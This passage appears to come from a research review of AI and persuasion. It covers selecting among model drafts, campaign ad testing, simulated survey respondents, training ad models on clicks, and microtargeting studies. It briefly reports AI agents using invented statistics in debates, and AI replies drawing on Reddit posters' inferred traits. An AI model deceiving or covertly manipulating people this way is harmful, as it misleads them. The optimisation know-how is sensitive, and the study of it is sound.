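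Replies based only on the post earned a delta 17% of the time, and replies that also drew on the author's inferred age, gender and politics did so 18% of the time, compared with 3% for human commenters. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts that received a reply, because the researchers dropped all posts that later disappeared from the site.

No group of posts received a randomly chosen candidate, so there is no baseline for the tournament. By a rough theoretical estimate, a perfect judge picking from 16 replies would have nearly doubled the success rate if the spread of effects was half the average. An average candidate would then have earned a delta about 9% of the time, still about three times the human rate. The judge was surely imperfect, so the average candidate's success rate would be higher than this and the contribution of selection smaller.

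A crowd can also pick the best outputs, but people disagree about what is persuasive. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, collected 192 debates between 13 students and nine AI set-ups. They showed pairs of excerpts to online workers, and seven workers judged which speaker in each pair was more persuasive. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the workers reached 0.188. One person's choice is therefore a poor predictor even of what other people will choose. Pooling the 9,702 judgements nevertheless gave a clear ranking, with all nine AI set-ups above every human. A campaign that used a crowd to choose its texts would need many raters per draft. It would also be assuming that the texts people call persuasive are the ones that change minds, which this study did not measure.

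Instead of picking outputs one at a time, a developer can train the model on past winners to try to improve its average output. There is little evidence that this works. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained the open Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, the effect rose by 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the Zurich study, a third group of replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. These replies went through the same 16-candidate tournament and succeeded 9% of the time, about half as often as replies from ordinary models.

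Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, tried a more refined version with 835 participants. They took a small Llama model already trained on persuasive arguments and trained it further on pairs of arguments about the same claim, one of which had moved its reader more than the other had. The extra training improved persuasion by 0.03 standard deviations. With about 167 people in each group, the margin of error is around 0.2, so a modest benefit remains possible. The experiment may also have been insensitive, since GPT-4's texts did no better than a neutral text, contrary to most studies.

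Noise could explain much of this, because a model trained on past successes also learns from conversations with people who would have changed their minds anyway.

### A tournament for human persuaders

Researchers can select persuaders as well as messages, and one study did retest the winners on new people. Before the main experiment in the debater study, Hackenburg and colleagues ran a four-round elimination tournament over three weeks, in which 1,154 online workers from the UK tried to change 2,634 people's views on policy in 9,475 text conversations. The researchers invited roughly the top tenth to the main experiment, where 87 of them competed alongside 132 unselected workers.

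The selected workers kept their advantage, moving people 7.2 points, about 50% more than the ordinary workers' 4.7. They did about as well as 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who moved people 6.9 points in a later experiment, and slightly less well than the elite debaters, who moved people 8.3 points.

Selection explains only part of the 2.5-point advantage. The selected workers also earned twice the hourly pay, knew the issues four days ahead and could win up to £1,000. They had each held about 13 practice conversations in the tournament. By the study's pooled estimate, true differences between persuaders of the same class have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. With that spread, even a perfect choice of the top tenth would add about 1.2 points, and the tournament's selection was far from perfect because contestants averaged only about eight conversations each.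 On these numbers, pay, preparation and practice account for at least half of the advantage. But the estimate of the spread is rough, and if ordinary workers differ more than that, selection accounts for a larger share.

AI models that had gone through no tournament beat the human winners by 5.6 points. A longer search among people would hardly have helped. The study estimated a separate effect for each human persuader in its first two experiments, and none of the 318 estimates was higher than the AI average of 13.9 points. The highest was 9.9 points, for a debater who had received extra coaching.

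In the study's final experiment, the researchers selected both the AI model and its strategy. They used Claude Opus 4.6, which had done best in their earlier experiments, and told it to explain what a donation achieves, a strategy that had worked in a previous study. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with the model gave 21.3 pence more on average than a control group, while those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. So a model picked for changing opinions was also good at raising money. But every AI conversation used the same model and strategy, so the experiment didn't measure how much worse an unselected model and strategy would have done.

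## Message testing by campaigns and advertisers

American campaigns were testing their advertisements in randomised experiments well before language models could write good ones. Swayable, one of several companies that sell such tests, tested advertisements supporting Democrats in 6 of the 30 House races that forecasters called toss-ups in 2018, and in 20 of 36 in 2022. Its records show how much the effects of real messages vary, and any gain from selecting among messages depends on that variation.

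### How much real advertisements differ

Hewitt and colleagues obtained every test of a candidate video that Swayable ran during the 2018 and 2020 elections. The archive covers 146 experiments with about half a million respondents, testing 617 advertisements from 51 campaigns. Campaigns could not withhold unsuccessful tests, so publication bias does not distort the results. In each experiment, people watched either one of the advertisements being tested or a public service announcement on a topic such as smoking. They then rated how likely they were to vote for the candidate, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 100.

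| Elections | Average effect on vote choice | Spread of effects | Spread as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.3 points | 1.4 points | 63% |
| 2020, below president | 1.2 points | 0.5 points | 40% |
| 2020, president | 0.8 points | 0.3 points | 40% |

The 2018 spread comes from *Errata for How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, which corrects the 1.5 given in the article's text. Hewitt and colleagues put the overall ratio of spread to average at 0.51, so an advertisement one standard deviation better than average persuades about one and a half times as many people as an average one.

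That ratio is probably a little too high for the choice a campaign faces. A campaign chooses among its own advertisements, and some of the variation in the archive is between experiments, which involved different races and respondents. Within experiments, the three spreads fall to 1.3, 0.4 and 0.3 points, or about 46% of the average overall. For the 2020 races below president, the within-experiment spread is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so some of those campaigns may have had nothing to gain from choosing.

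### Why campaigns can't choose by eye

Hewitt and colleagues found little evidence that strong advertisements share recognisable features that a campaign could copy instead of testing. Research assistants coded the videos for features that academics and consultants consider important, including a negative tone, appeals to anger, new facts about a candidate and testimonials from ordinary people. Hewitt's team checked 39 links between a feature and an outcome, and only one was statistically significant in the same direction in every set of elections where it could be checked. That link was between pushiness and favourability. Pushier advertisements raised a candidate's favourability more in both 2020 sets, although they did not reliably do more for vote choice. Even that finding would be hard to use, because the research assistants barely agreed on which advertisements were pushy.

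Together, the main features explained between 0% and 39% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. To use these features, a campaign would need to know in advance which ones will matter in its election, and those changed from one election to the next.

Professional experience doesn't seem to make people better at predicting which messages persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups to predict the effects of campaign messages. Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024) reports that the test covered 172 messages on 21 issues and that the professionals were no more accurate than members of the public. Neither group did much better than chance, according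 to Cosmos magazine's *No-one is good at judging spin*.

This limits what curation can achieve. A careful reader can discard drafts that miss the point, as happened with two of the GPT-3 propaganda articles, but ranking the remaining drafts is much harder.

### What testing is worth

Hewitt and colleagues simulated a typical US Senate campaign with a fixed media budget. Each advertisement costs $15,000 to produce, and each survey respondent costs $2.50. The campaign airs the advertisement with the highest test score and spends the rest of its budget on airtime, where an average advertisement wins one net vote for every $200. The advertisements' true effects follow a normal distribution with a spread of 0.51 times the average effect.

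Under these assumptions, campaigns do best when they spend 10% to 13% of their budget on making and testing extra advertisements. A $1 million campaign then gains 1,581 votes on top of the 5,000 it would have won without testing, an increase of 32%. A $5 million campaign gains 15,197 on top of 25,000, or 61%. The richer campaign gains more because it can test more advertisements on more people and then buy more airtime for the best one. If the spread were only 1% of the average, the best plan would be not to test.

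The best-of-N formula, with its correction for noise, closely matches these results. It requires a figure for how much individual answers vary for reasons unrelated to the advertisement, which the simulation's published assumptions omit. A value of 34 points on the 100-point scale fits well. With that value, the formula predicts that the $1 million campaign should test about six advertisements on 20,000 people and gain about 1,590 votes, and that the $5 million campaign should test about 16 on 100,000 people and gain about 15,200. The formula can therefore give rough answers for cases the simulation did not cover.

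The vote totals depend heavily on the price of $200 per vote. Broockman, one of the researchers, told the marketing publication WARC that persuading one voter in a race between parties costs "about $3,000". At that price, the $1 million campaign would win about 333 votes without testing and 105 more with it. The percentage gain from testing and the best share of the budget to spend on it would stay the same.

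### Whether survey winners also win votes

A more serious uncertainty is whether the advertisement that performs best in a survey also performs best on television. The simulation assumes that every advertisement loses the same proportion of its effect outside the survey. For the 2020 races below president, the researchers estimate that watching an advertisement in a survey moves people about 100 times as much as one exposure on television. Dividing every effect by 100 doesn't change the ranking or the percentage gains, so under this assumption selection is as useful on television as in the survey.

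If the survey ranking holds only partly in the field, the gain in effectiveness is multiplied by the correlation between survey and field effects, while the cost of testing stays the same. At a correlation of 0.5, the $1 million campaign in the example gains about 480 votes instead of 1,590. Below 0.28, it would have done better to spend the testing money on airtime. The $5 million campaign still gains about 6,400 votes at a correlation of 0.5 and breaks even at 0.13.

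Hewitt and colleagues know of no direct test of the assumption. Such a test would require measuring the effects of many advertisements in the field. They cite encouraging indirect evidence. Earlier research found that the messages that persuade best in surveys also tend to do best on measures of behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues also reanalysed experiments that tested policy advertisements twice, six months apart, and found that those that did better in the first round tended to do better in the second.

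In other studies, however, messages that did well on one measure did not reliably do well on another. Early in the pandemic, researchers looked for short messages that would persuade Americans to follow public health advice, and people rated several as more persuasive than a standard message. But *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* reports that none of the four messages chosen for further testing consistently beat the standard one in raising people's intentions to comply. One apparent winner lost its advantage in a nearly identical study about two weeks later. The first result may have been a false positive, or public opinion may have hardened in the meantime. In the petition experiments with AI models, changes in opinion were a poor predictor of signatures.

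Surveying people immediately after they see an advertisement could also mislead a campaign. Some advertisements may have a large effect that fades quickly, while others have a smaller initial effect that lasts longer, and an immediate survey would favour the first kind. Kalla and Broockman (2017) warn campaigns not to be fooled by early data suggesting that they can persuade meaningful numbers of voters.

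The assumption could also understate the value of testing. Some survey respondents may report a change of mind because they sense that one is expected, and this could raise the measured effect of every advertisement by the same amount. Suppose the measured effects average 1.2 points, with a spread of 0.5 points between advertisements, and 0.4 points of that average come from such responses. The real average is then 0.8 points, and the spread is 63% of the average instead of 42%, so choosing well matters more than the survey suggests.

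### What changes when drafts are nearly free

In the simulation, extra advertisements cost the $1 million campaign $75,000 and respondents cost it $50,000. A language model can write a script or a text advertisement for almost nothing. Filming still costs money, so the saving applies first to text. But suppose that drafting becomes free and everything else stays the same, including the average effect and the spread. The formula then gives these results:

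| | $1 million campaign | $5 million campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Votes without testing | 5,000 | 25,000 |
| Votes with testing, at $15,000 per advertisement | 6,581 | 40,197 |
| Votes with testing, if drafts are free | about 7,500 | about 43,500 |
| Best number of free drafts to test | about 17 | about 45 |
| Spending on respondents, if drafts are free | $90,000 | $400,000 |

Paying respondents is now the whole cost of testing, and this limits how many drafts a campaign can test. The $1 million campaign could have a model write thousands of drafts, but each one added to the test leaves fewer respondents for the others. If it tested a hundred, it would win at most about 6,800 votes.

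Campaigns already test messages that people write, so AI adds only the difference between the second and third rows. For the $1 million campaign, that is about 900 votes, or 14%. Comparing the tested AI messages with the model's average output would show a 50% increase, and a reader might wrongly attribute all of it to the model. The $5 million campaign gains only 8% from free drafts because it could already afford to make and test many advertisements. Free drafts therefore slightly reduce the advantage that testing gives to rich campaigns.

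These figures assume that AI drafts match human ones in average persuasiveness and in how much they vary. If both were 10% higher, the campaign would win at least 10% more votes, which is comparable to the whole gain from free drafting. But much of the evidence that AI beats campaign advertising comes from conversations, including the comparison by Chen and colleagues. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares its own conversation effects with the averages in the Swayable archive and finds them at least as large. Those effects depended on the models' instructions, which are the only part of a conversation that a campaign can test in advance. Models told to argue for a side moved people 10.6 percentage points more than models that discussed the topic naturally, which had no detectable effect.

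For fixed messages, the closest comparison in method so far is the GPT-3 propaganda experiment, where the average AI article did slightly worse than the human-written originals. Newer models may well do better. But the spread in effects among AI articles on the same topic was only about a third of the average effect. At that ratio, the $1 million campaign would win at most about 6,100 votes even with free AI drafts. It wins more, 6,581, by testing a handful of expensive human advertisements, because their effects differ more.

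### Replacing respondents with simulated ones

A campaign could try to remove the remaining cost by testing its messages on a model instead of on people. The model receives a profile, such as a 52-year-old Republican woman with a college degree, and answers a survey question as that person might, with or without first seeing the message. The predicted treatment effect is the difference between the averages of many such answers with and without the message. Start-ups such as Aaru already sell "AI polls" based on simulated respondents (Morris, 2025, *AI can't replace polling*). *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a paper on improving such simulations, lists testing manipulative messages at scale as a possible misuse in its ethics statement.

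The best evidence that this works is in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., 2026). The researchers collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants, and had GPT-4 simulate the respondents. Its predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. The correlation was also high for studies that were not yet public when GPT-4's training data ended, so memorization can't explain the result. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.85 from an earlier version of the study.

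The predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, in the German newspaper taz. A campaign could still use the predictions to choose between drafts, because doubling every effect leaves the ranking unchanged, but it could overestimate how many votes its spending will win. La Nueva España's *Inteligencia artificial y encuestas electorales* (2026) says that Spanish parties could likewise use GPT-4 to choose between two slogans but should not trust its estimate of how many people either one would persuade.

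But a model can more easily achieve a high correlation across 70 different experiments than across rival drafts for one candidate. Effects vary in size by topic and question, so a model that can predict this variation will score well even if it can't rank two messages on the same topic. Megastudies, which test many interventions side by side, are closer to a campaign's problem. In 15 megastudies with 606 effects, Ashokkumar and colleagues found lower correlations, though these were still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

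Language models can simulate realistic survey answers and still give inaccurate estimates of a message's effect. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 participants in a study of 11 climate messages and exercises across 62 countries. The simulated answers were almost as close to people's real answers as the predictions of simple regressions. But the estimated treatment effects were off by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, roughly twice the error of the regressions. When Li and Ji chose the prompt that gave the most realistic answers, the error in the effects usually grew. For environmental action, it rose from 8 to 44 points with one of the three language models.

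The models also seemed to predict behaviour from attitudes. The correlation between believing in climate change and taking environmental action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 among those simulated by GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers reversed a message's persuasive force, the predicted effect on beliefs generally fell, as it should, but the predicted effect on action followed no consistent pattern. All three models were small and already dated, so stronger ones may do better. The study also focused on the size of the errors, whereas a campaign mainly needs to rank messages correctly.

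One possible source of error is that a simulated person has few fixed traits. If a prompt specifies only age and sex, the model has to fill in party and ideology, and the message may influence how it does so. The simulated readers would then differ from the non-readers in their politics before any effect of the message, a problem that random assignment prevents in a real experiment. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that such a simulation is really an observational study, in which differences between the groups can be mistaken for effects of the message.

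More training can make a model's answers more realistic. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments, and their best model's predictions for new studies matched the distribution of human answers 36% more closely. Given Li and Ji's results, a campaign would still have to check that such a model predicts effects better. Chen, Hu and Lu (*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, 2025) tested predictions about behaviour outside surveys and reached 78% accuracy on 276 economics experiments. Their method had particular trouble with complex social issues such as ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, which are common in political messages.

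Simulated respondents could help a campaign even if they were much less accurate than people, because it can test far more drafts with them. In the earlier example, the $1 million campaign won about 7,500 votes by testing 17 free drafts on real people. It could win as many votes by using only simulated respondents to choose from 1,000 drafts, if the simulated effects correlated at 0.30 with the true effects. If those 1,000 drafts contained only 50 distinct ideas, the correlation would have to be 0.44. Either value seems plausible for rival messages in one campaign, but the published correlations don't establish that simulations reach it.

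Combining the two methods looks more promising. The campaign could use simulated respondents to cut 1,000 drafts to 17 and then test those on real people. With a correlation of 0.30, it would win about 9,000 votes, or about 8,100 if there were only 50 distinct ideas. If the simulation were worthless, the campaign would lose almost nothing, because its 17 drafts would be no worse than a random selection. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026) reach a similar view about research in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. They call simulated samples unreliable substitutes for people, but they show how a model's predictions can make a real experiment more precise.

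Simulation could therefore make selection less limited by the cost of respondents. In these examples, the screening step adds 600 to 1,500 votes to the 7,500 gained from free drafts and human testing, so it could matter as much as free drafting.

### Training a model on clicks

Online advertisers already combine AI drafting, human choice and automatic testing. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, describe how this works at Meta, Facebook's parent company. An advertiser types an ad's text, and a language model suggests variations. The advertiser can use, edit or ignore them and select up to five versions to run. Meta's delivery system then shows the best-performing versions more often.

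The researchers wanted the model to write better suggestions in the first place. They took pairs of past advertisements that differed only in their text and trained a reward model to predict which version had drawn more clicks per view. They then trained a small Llama 2 model with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce high-scoring outputs more often, using the reward model's predictions as scores. For ten weeks in early 2024, a random half of the experiment's 34,849 US advertisers had access to the resulting model, AdLlama. The others had a version of the same model trained only to imitate selected examples. In total, the advertisers created about 640,000 ad variations.

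With AdLlama, the share of views that led to a click rose from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the relative increase is wide, from just under 1% to about 13%. Advertisers also created 18.5% more variations, but they did not create more advertisements.

This result contrasts with the attempts to train models on successful persuasive conversations, which achieved little. A likely reason is that the advertising data gave better feedback. Thousands of people see each advertisement on Facebook, so its click rate is some evidence of how well the text works, whereas each conversation had only one participant. The advertising model was trained on only one round of past data, and the researchers suggest feeding the results of AI-written advertisements back into it. A campaign with enough traffic could do the same, gradually improving its average draft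 as well as picking the best ones.

The trial does not separate the model's contribution from those of the advertiser and the platform. Advertisers with AdLlama ran more variations, which gave Meta's system more to choose from. Suppose click rates for versions of one advertisement had a spread of 20% of their average, and the typical number of versions rose by 18.5%, from 3 to about 3.6. If the system always chose the best version, the extra versions would raise clicks by about 2% even if AdLlama wrote no better than the other model. Advertisers may also have chosen better or worse from AdLlama's suggestions than from the other model's. Because both groups had an AI model, the 6.7% measures the benefit of one kind of training over another, not the benefit of AI over human writers or of selection over no selection.

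Clicks are also a weak substitute for persuasion. Jiang and colleagues treat them as a stand-in even for purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal. A click may be a useful first step for a campaign that wants donations or sign-ups, but voters can click on an advertisement out of anger or curiosity without changing their minds, or be persuaded without clicking. A campaign that trained its model on clicks would get better at attracting attention but would still need an experiment that measures opinions or votes to find out whether it was persuading anyone.

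## Experiments on sending different messages to different people

The campaigns described so far mostly look for one message that works best across the whole audience. A campaign that uses targeting instead chooses which message each person gets, or which people to contact. Tailoring the message helps only if different people respond best to different messages. Selecting whom to contact helps whenever some people are easier to influence than others, even if the same message works best for everyone.

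### When fitting the message to the person helps

Suppose half of an electorate is younger and half older, and a campaign has two messages. The table shows how many people per 100 each message persuades.

| | Younger voters | Older voters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Message B | 2 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Best message for each group | 5 | 3 | 4 |

Sending everyone message A persuades 3 in 100 voters, while sending A to younger voters and B to older ones persuades 4. A campaign that knows the true effects can't persuade fewer people by matching messages to groups this way, because no group gets a message that works worse on it than A.

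But the gain can be zero. If message B persuaded only 0.5 in 100 older voters, message A would persuade more people in both groups. Younger voters would still be five times as easy to persuade as older ones, but the campaign would have no reason to send the two groups different messages.

The formula for the best of N drafts extends to this case. As before, m is the average effect of the drafts and t is the spread of effects between them. Let u be the spread due to fit, meaning how far a draft's effect in one group typically departs from what the draft's overall quality and the group's general persuadability would predict. With many groups, normally distributed effects and perfect knowledge,

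best single draft = m + t · k(N)

best draft for each group = m + √(t² + u²) · k(N)

Suppose a campaign has ten drafts with an average effect of 2 points, and t, the spread in their overall quality, is 1 point. The best single draft then persuades 3.54 people in 100. Choosing the best draft for each group raises this to 3.72 (a 5% gain) if u, the spread in how different groups respond to the same draft, is half a point, and to 4.18 (an 18% gain) if u is 1 point. Targeting adds a lot only if groups differ in their responses to the drafts more than the drafts differ in overall quality.

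### Learning who responds to what

A campaign has to estimate these effects, and its estimates become much noisier when it divides the audience into groups. Suppose message A persuades 3 in 100 people and message B persuades 1 in 100, in every group. The campaign shows each message to 1,000 test readers. If it picks one winner for everyone, it picks A 81% of the time and can expect to persuade 2.6 in 100. If it instead splits the readers into ten groups and picks a winner in each, it will pick B by chance in almost four groups out of ten and can expect to persuade only 2.2 in 100.

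Real differences between groups also take more readers to detect. The gap between two messages' effects may be larger in one half of an audience than in the other. Measuring that difference as precisely as the overall gap takes four times as many readers. If the difference is half as large as the gap, detecting it with the same confidence takes sixteen times as many.

*Randomized experiments to detect and estimate social influence in networks* (2017) warns that searching through many subgroups will turn up one that was merely lucky. If a message works equally well in 20 separate subgroups, there is a 64% chance that at least one will test as different at the 5% significance level.

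### Choosing among tested advertisements

In *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting* (2023), Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues gave microtargeting (targeting that uses data on individuals) a fair chance by collecting a lot of data first. According to MIT News, in *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, the researchers made video advertisements about two policies, the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 and universal basic income. In the first phase, more than 23,000 people either watched one advertisement or read only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model then used their answers to predict which advertisement would work best for which kind of person.

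In the second phase, over 5,000 participants each saw the advertisement the model picked for them, the one that performed best in the first phase, a random one, or just the basic information. The researchers chose the advertisements using one set of answers and scored them using another, so the winner's curse can't inflate the comparison.

When every advertisement promoted the same policy, targeting by a single attribute, such as party, moved opinion about 70% more than showing everyone the best single advertisement. Adding further attributes, such as age or moral values, brought no extra benefit. Finer differences between people may hardly matter, or even 23,000 people may have been too few to detect them. The advantage of targeting varied substantially between the two policies and was smaller in a second experiment that simulated a less common kind of campaign.

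Later accounts of this work differ. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, cite it as evidence that targeting has a significant advantage that depends on the issue. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues (2024), in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, conclude from existing work that microtargeted messages rarely beat the single most persuasive one. Hackenburg and Margetts describe the experiment more accurately, because it compared targeted messages with the single most persuasive one and the targeted messages did better.

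A gain of 70% implies strong disagreement between groups. In the example with ten drafts, u would have to be about 2.4 times t. This is conceivable for immigration, where an argument that appeals to one party's supporters may put off the other's. Gilbert + Tobin's *Political micro targeting*, a law firm's summary of the paper, uses immigration to illustrate the advantage.

The effects of advertisements for candidates seem to vary much less between audiences. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 presidential election on 34,000 people in 59 experiments. The effects were small whoever sent the advertisement and whichever party the viewer supported. Tappin (2024), who also led the study with the 70% gain, used hundreds of experiments on real campaigns' advertisements to simulate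 what targeting could add. The simulated gain, reported in *Quantifying the persuasive impact of ad-targeting*, a talk about work in progress, was small, and perhaps negligible given how campaigns currently work.

One experiment with candidate advertisements did report a large gain. Jacobs-Harukawa (2021), in *Does Microtargeting Work?*, trained a model to allocate five advertisements attacking Joe Biden during the 2020 election. Among people with no party allegiance who had not yet voted, the study found that targeting raised the share with an anti-Biden view by 8.7 percentage points and cut the share intending to vote for him by 7.1 points. But these effects were measured against a comparison group that saw the advertisements at random.

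In the example with messages A and B, random allocation persuades 2.75 people in 100, so targeting appears to gain 1.25 when compared with random allocation but gains only 1 over the best single message. With five advertisements of uneven quality, this overstatement could be much larger. The result also covers only one part of the sample, where chance has more influence. The scales differ, but gains of 7 to 9 points from targeting would be surprising when the full effect of an advertisement on vote choice averaged only 0.8 to 2.3 points in the archive that Hewitt and colleagues analysed.

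### Messages that a model writes for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each person, which no campaign could afford to pay staff to do. Hackenburg and Margetts tested this with GPT-4 on 8,587 American adults. Participants first reported ten attributes, including age, religion, occupation, party and ideology. Most then read a message of about 200 words that GPT-4 wrote on the spot using one to nine of those attributes. Others read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data, or one it fitted to attributes the reader did not have. A control group read no message. The effects below are in percentage points.

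| Issue | Fitted to the reader | No personal data | Fitted to the wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Average, weighted by precision | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

On average, the fitted messages did slightly worse than the generic ones, though chance could explain the difference. The reported p-value implies a 95% interval from about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so a large benefit from this method is unlikely. Each additional attribute given to GPT-4 changed the effect by 0.13 points, which is also statistically indistinguishable from zero.

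This is consistent with the rule that sending each group its best message can't do worse than sending everyone the same one, because the experiment didn't identify anyone's best message. GPT-4 wrote one personalised message per reader, and nobody tested these messages beforehand. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may misrepresent what particular groups believe, or reduce them to stereotypes. The generic messages were also untested, so personalisation failed to beat even the model's average generic output, an easier standard than the best single advertisement in the experiment by Tappin's team.

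Messages about NATO lost almost all of their effect when they were fitted to the wrong attributes. LSE Impact of Social Sciences' *Nano targeting or mass appeal* (2025) describes a similar risk for climate messages matched to individuals. Support for climate protection fell more among people shown messages they were predicted to dislike than it rose among those shown messages they were predicted to like. The matched messages beat a broad appeal only among people who already favoured climate action.

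In conversations, personalisation has a small but measurable benefit. The institute study by Hackenburg and colleagues tested three methods. In the simplest, the model's instructions included the participant's initial rating and their own explanation of it. In the second, the researchers trained models on conversations labelled with this information and nine demographic and political details. In the third, a reward model used the same data to choose each reply. Across all methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), about 5% of the average effect, and no single method added more than 1 point. The benefit may be small because people reveal their concerns as they talk to a model, so even a model without a profile can respond to those concerns.

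*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found similar results with an older model. A single generic AI message, microtargeted messages and interactive versions mostly moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither microtargeting nor interaction was demonstrably more persuasive than the generic message.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) reported a much larger benefit in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*. In their experiment, 900 people each argued an assigned side in short online debates against either GPT-4 or another person. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The odds that a participant would agree more with the opposing side after the debate were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a person without it.

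That figure combines the effect of personalisation with the effect of replacing a person with GPT-4. Without personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds by 21.9%, which is within the margin of error. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 suggests that the personal data raised the odds by about 49%. The p-value for this comparison was 0.04, so the true figure could be from about 2% to more than 100%. Each AI condition had only 150 participants, whereas the institute's experiments had tens of thousands.

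The debate format may also have made personal data more useful. Salvi and colleagues told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage. That left little room for the facts that made the institute's models persuasive, so choosing the right argument may have mattered more. Yet they found no clear difference in style between the personalised and unpersonalised texts, and human opponents given the same information were no more persuasive.

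### Personality matching and the choice of comparison

Studies that match messages to personality report more consistent success, but most of the results below don't measure whether people changed their minds. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies with 1,788 people in total. In the first, GPT-3 wrote pairs of iPhone advertisements for people at opposite ends of a personality trait, such as one for an enthusiastic extravert and one for someone reserved and quiet. Participants marked on a scale which of the two they found more effective, then filled in a personality questionnaire.

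In a repeat of that study with 471 people, extraversion predicted a preference for the extravert advertisement with a standardised coefficient of 0.29. If both advertisements were equally appealing overall, that would mean about 59% of people preferred the one written for their side of the trait. The coefficients were 0.20 for conscientiousness, 0.16 for openness and zero for agreeableness. Telling participants that an AI had written the advertisements to suit different personalities did not reliably change these results.

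A participant who prefers the advertisement for extraverts to the one for introverts might like a generic advertisement just as much. In Hackenburg and Margetts's data, fitted messages had 55% more effect than messages fitted to the wrong attributes, but 22% less effect than generic ones. A study with only the first comparison would have suggested that personalisation works. Matz and colleagues conclude that personalised messages are more influential than non-personalised ones. Their first studies can't establish that, though their later ones used other measures.

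In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024), Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky tested political advertisements matched to personality and called the effects "rather small". They estimate that replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match would persuade an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000. They counted a person as persuaded if that person rated the advertisement's persuasiveness above the midpoint of a five-point scale, and did not measure whether anyone changed their vote. In the pandemic experiments described earlier, messages that people rated as more persuasive did not consistently change their intentions.

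Warning people that they are being targeted does not seem to remove the advantage. In three studies, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues showed people pop-up warnings alongside personality-matched advertisements, and the matched advertisements remained more persuasive than unmatched ones (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025).

Newer work has not settled how much matching a message to its reader adds. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared advertisements written by AI and by humans. When both wrote for a particular personality, 400 participants preferred the AI version 51.1% of the time, which is no clear difference. When both used general principles, such as authority or scarcity, 800 participants preferred the AI version 59.1% of the time. Models could be better at broad appeals than at personal ones,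 but the images included in the second study could also explain the higher figure. Neither study compared a personalised advertisement with a generic one by the same writer.

Other experiments change two things at once. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), a review that calls the evidence on microtargeting mixed, describes one in which AI agents used invented statistics in personalised debates and outperformed human arguments. The invented statistics alone could explain that result. In another, models rewrote ineffective arguments to suit liberals or conservatives, and readers rated the new versions higher, but the rewriting could have improved the arguments for everyone.

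### Whether small gains set a limit

Hackenburg and Margetts warn against treating their result as the most a model could achieve with personal data. They tested one model with one kind of prompt, and they suggest that their finding may be a lower bound. Their reasoning is sound, because researchers can learn little about the effect of well-tailored messages by testing poorly tailored ones.

Teeny and Matz, two of the researchers behind the personality studies, argued in a published response that the null result was to be expected, because the messages were not personalised enough and simple demographics are a weaker basis for personalisation than psychological traits. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agree that other methods may work, but defend their choice of data because campaigns have and commonly use party, age and ethnicity, whereas psychological profiles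 are harder to get. They also point out that their experiment measured attitudes directly, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

The gains have stayed small in other realistic tests. The institute's models had each participant's own explanation of their view, which is more than a voter file contains, but tailoring still added less than half a point on average. Metson's *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring* reports a field experiment with the 9,293 people on a British pressure group's mailing list. Emails tailored to individual supporters collected no more petition signatures than standard ones unless they openly stated that they had been tailored. Those that did performed substantially better, perhaps because supporters took the effort as a sign that the organisation was responsive to them.

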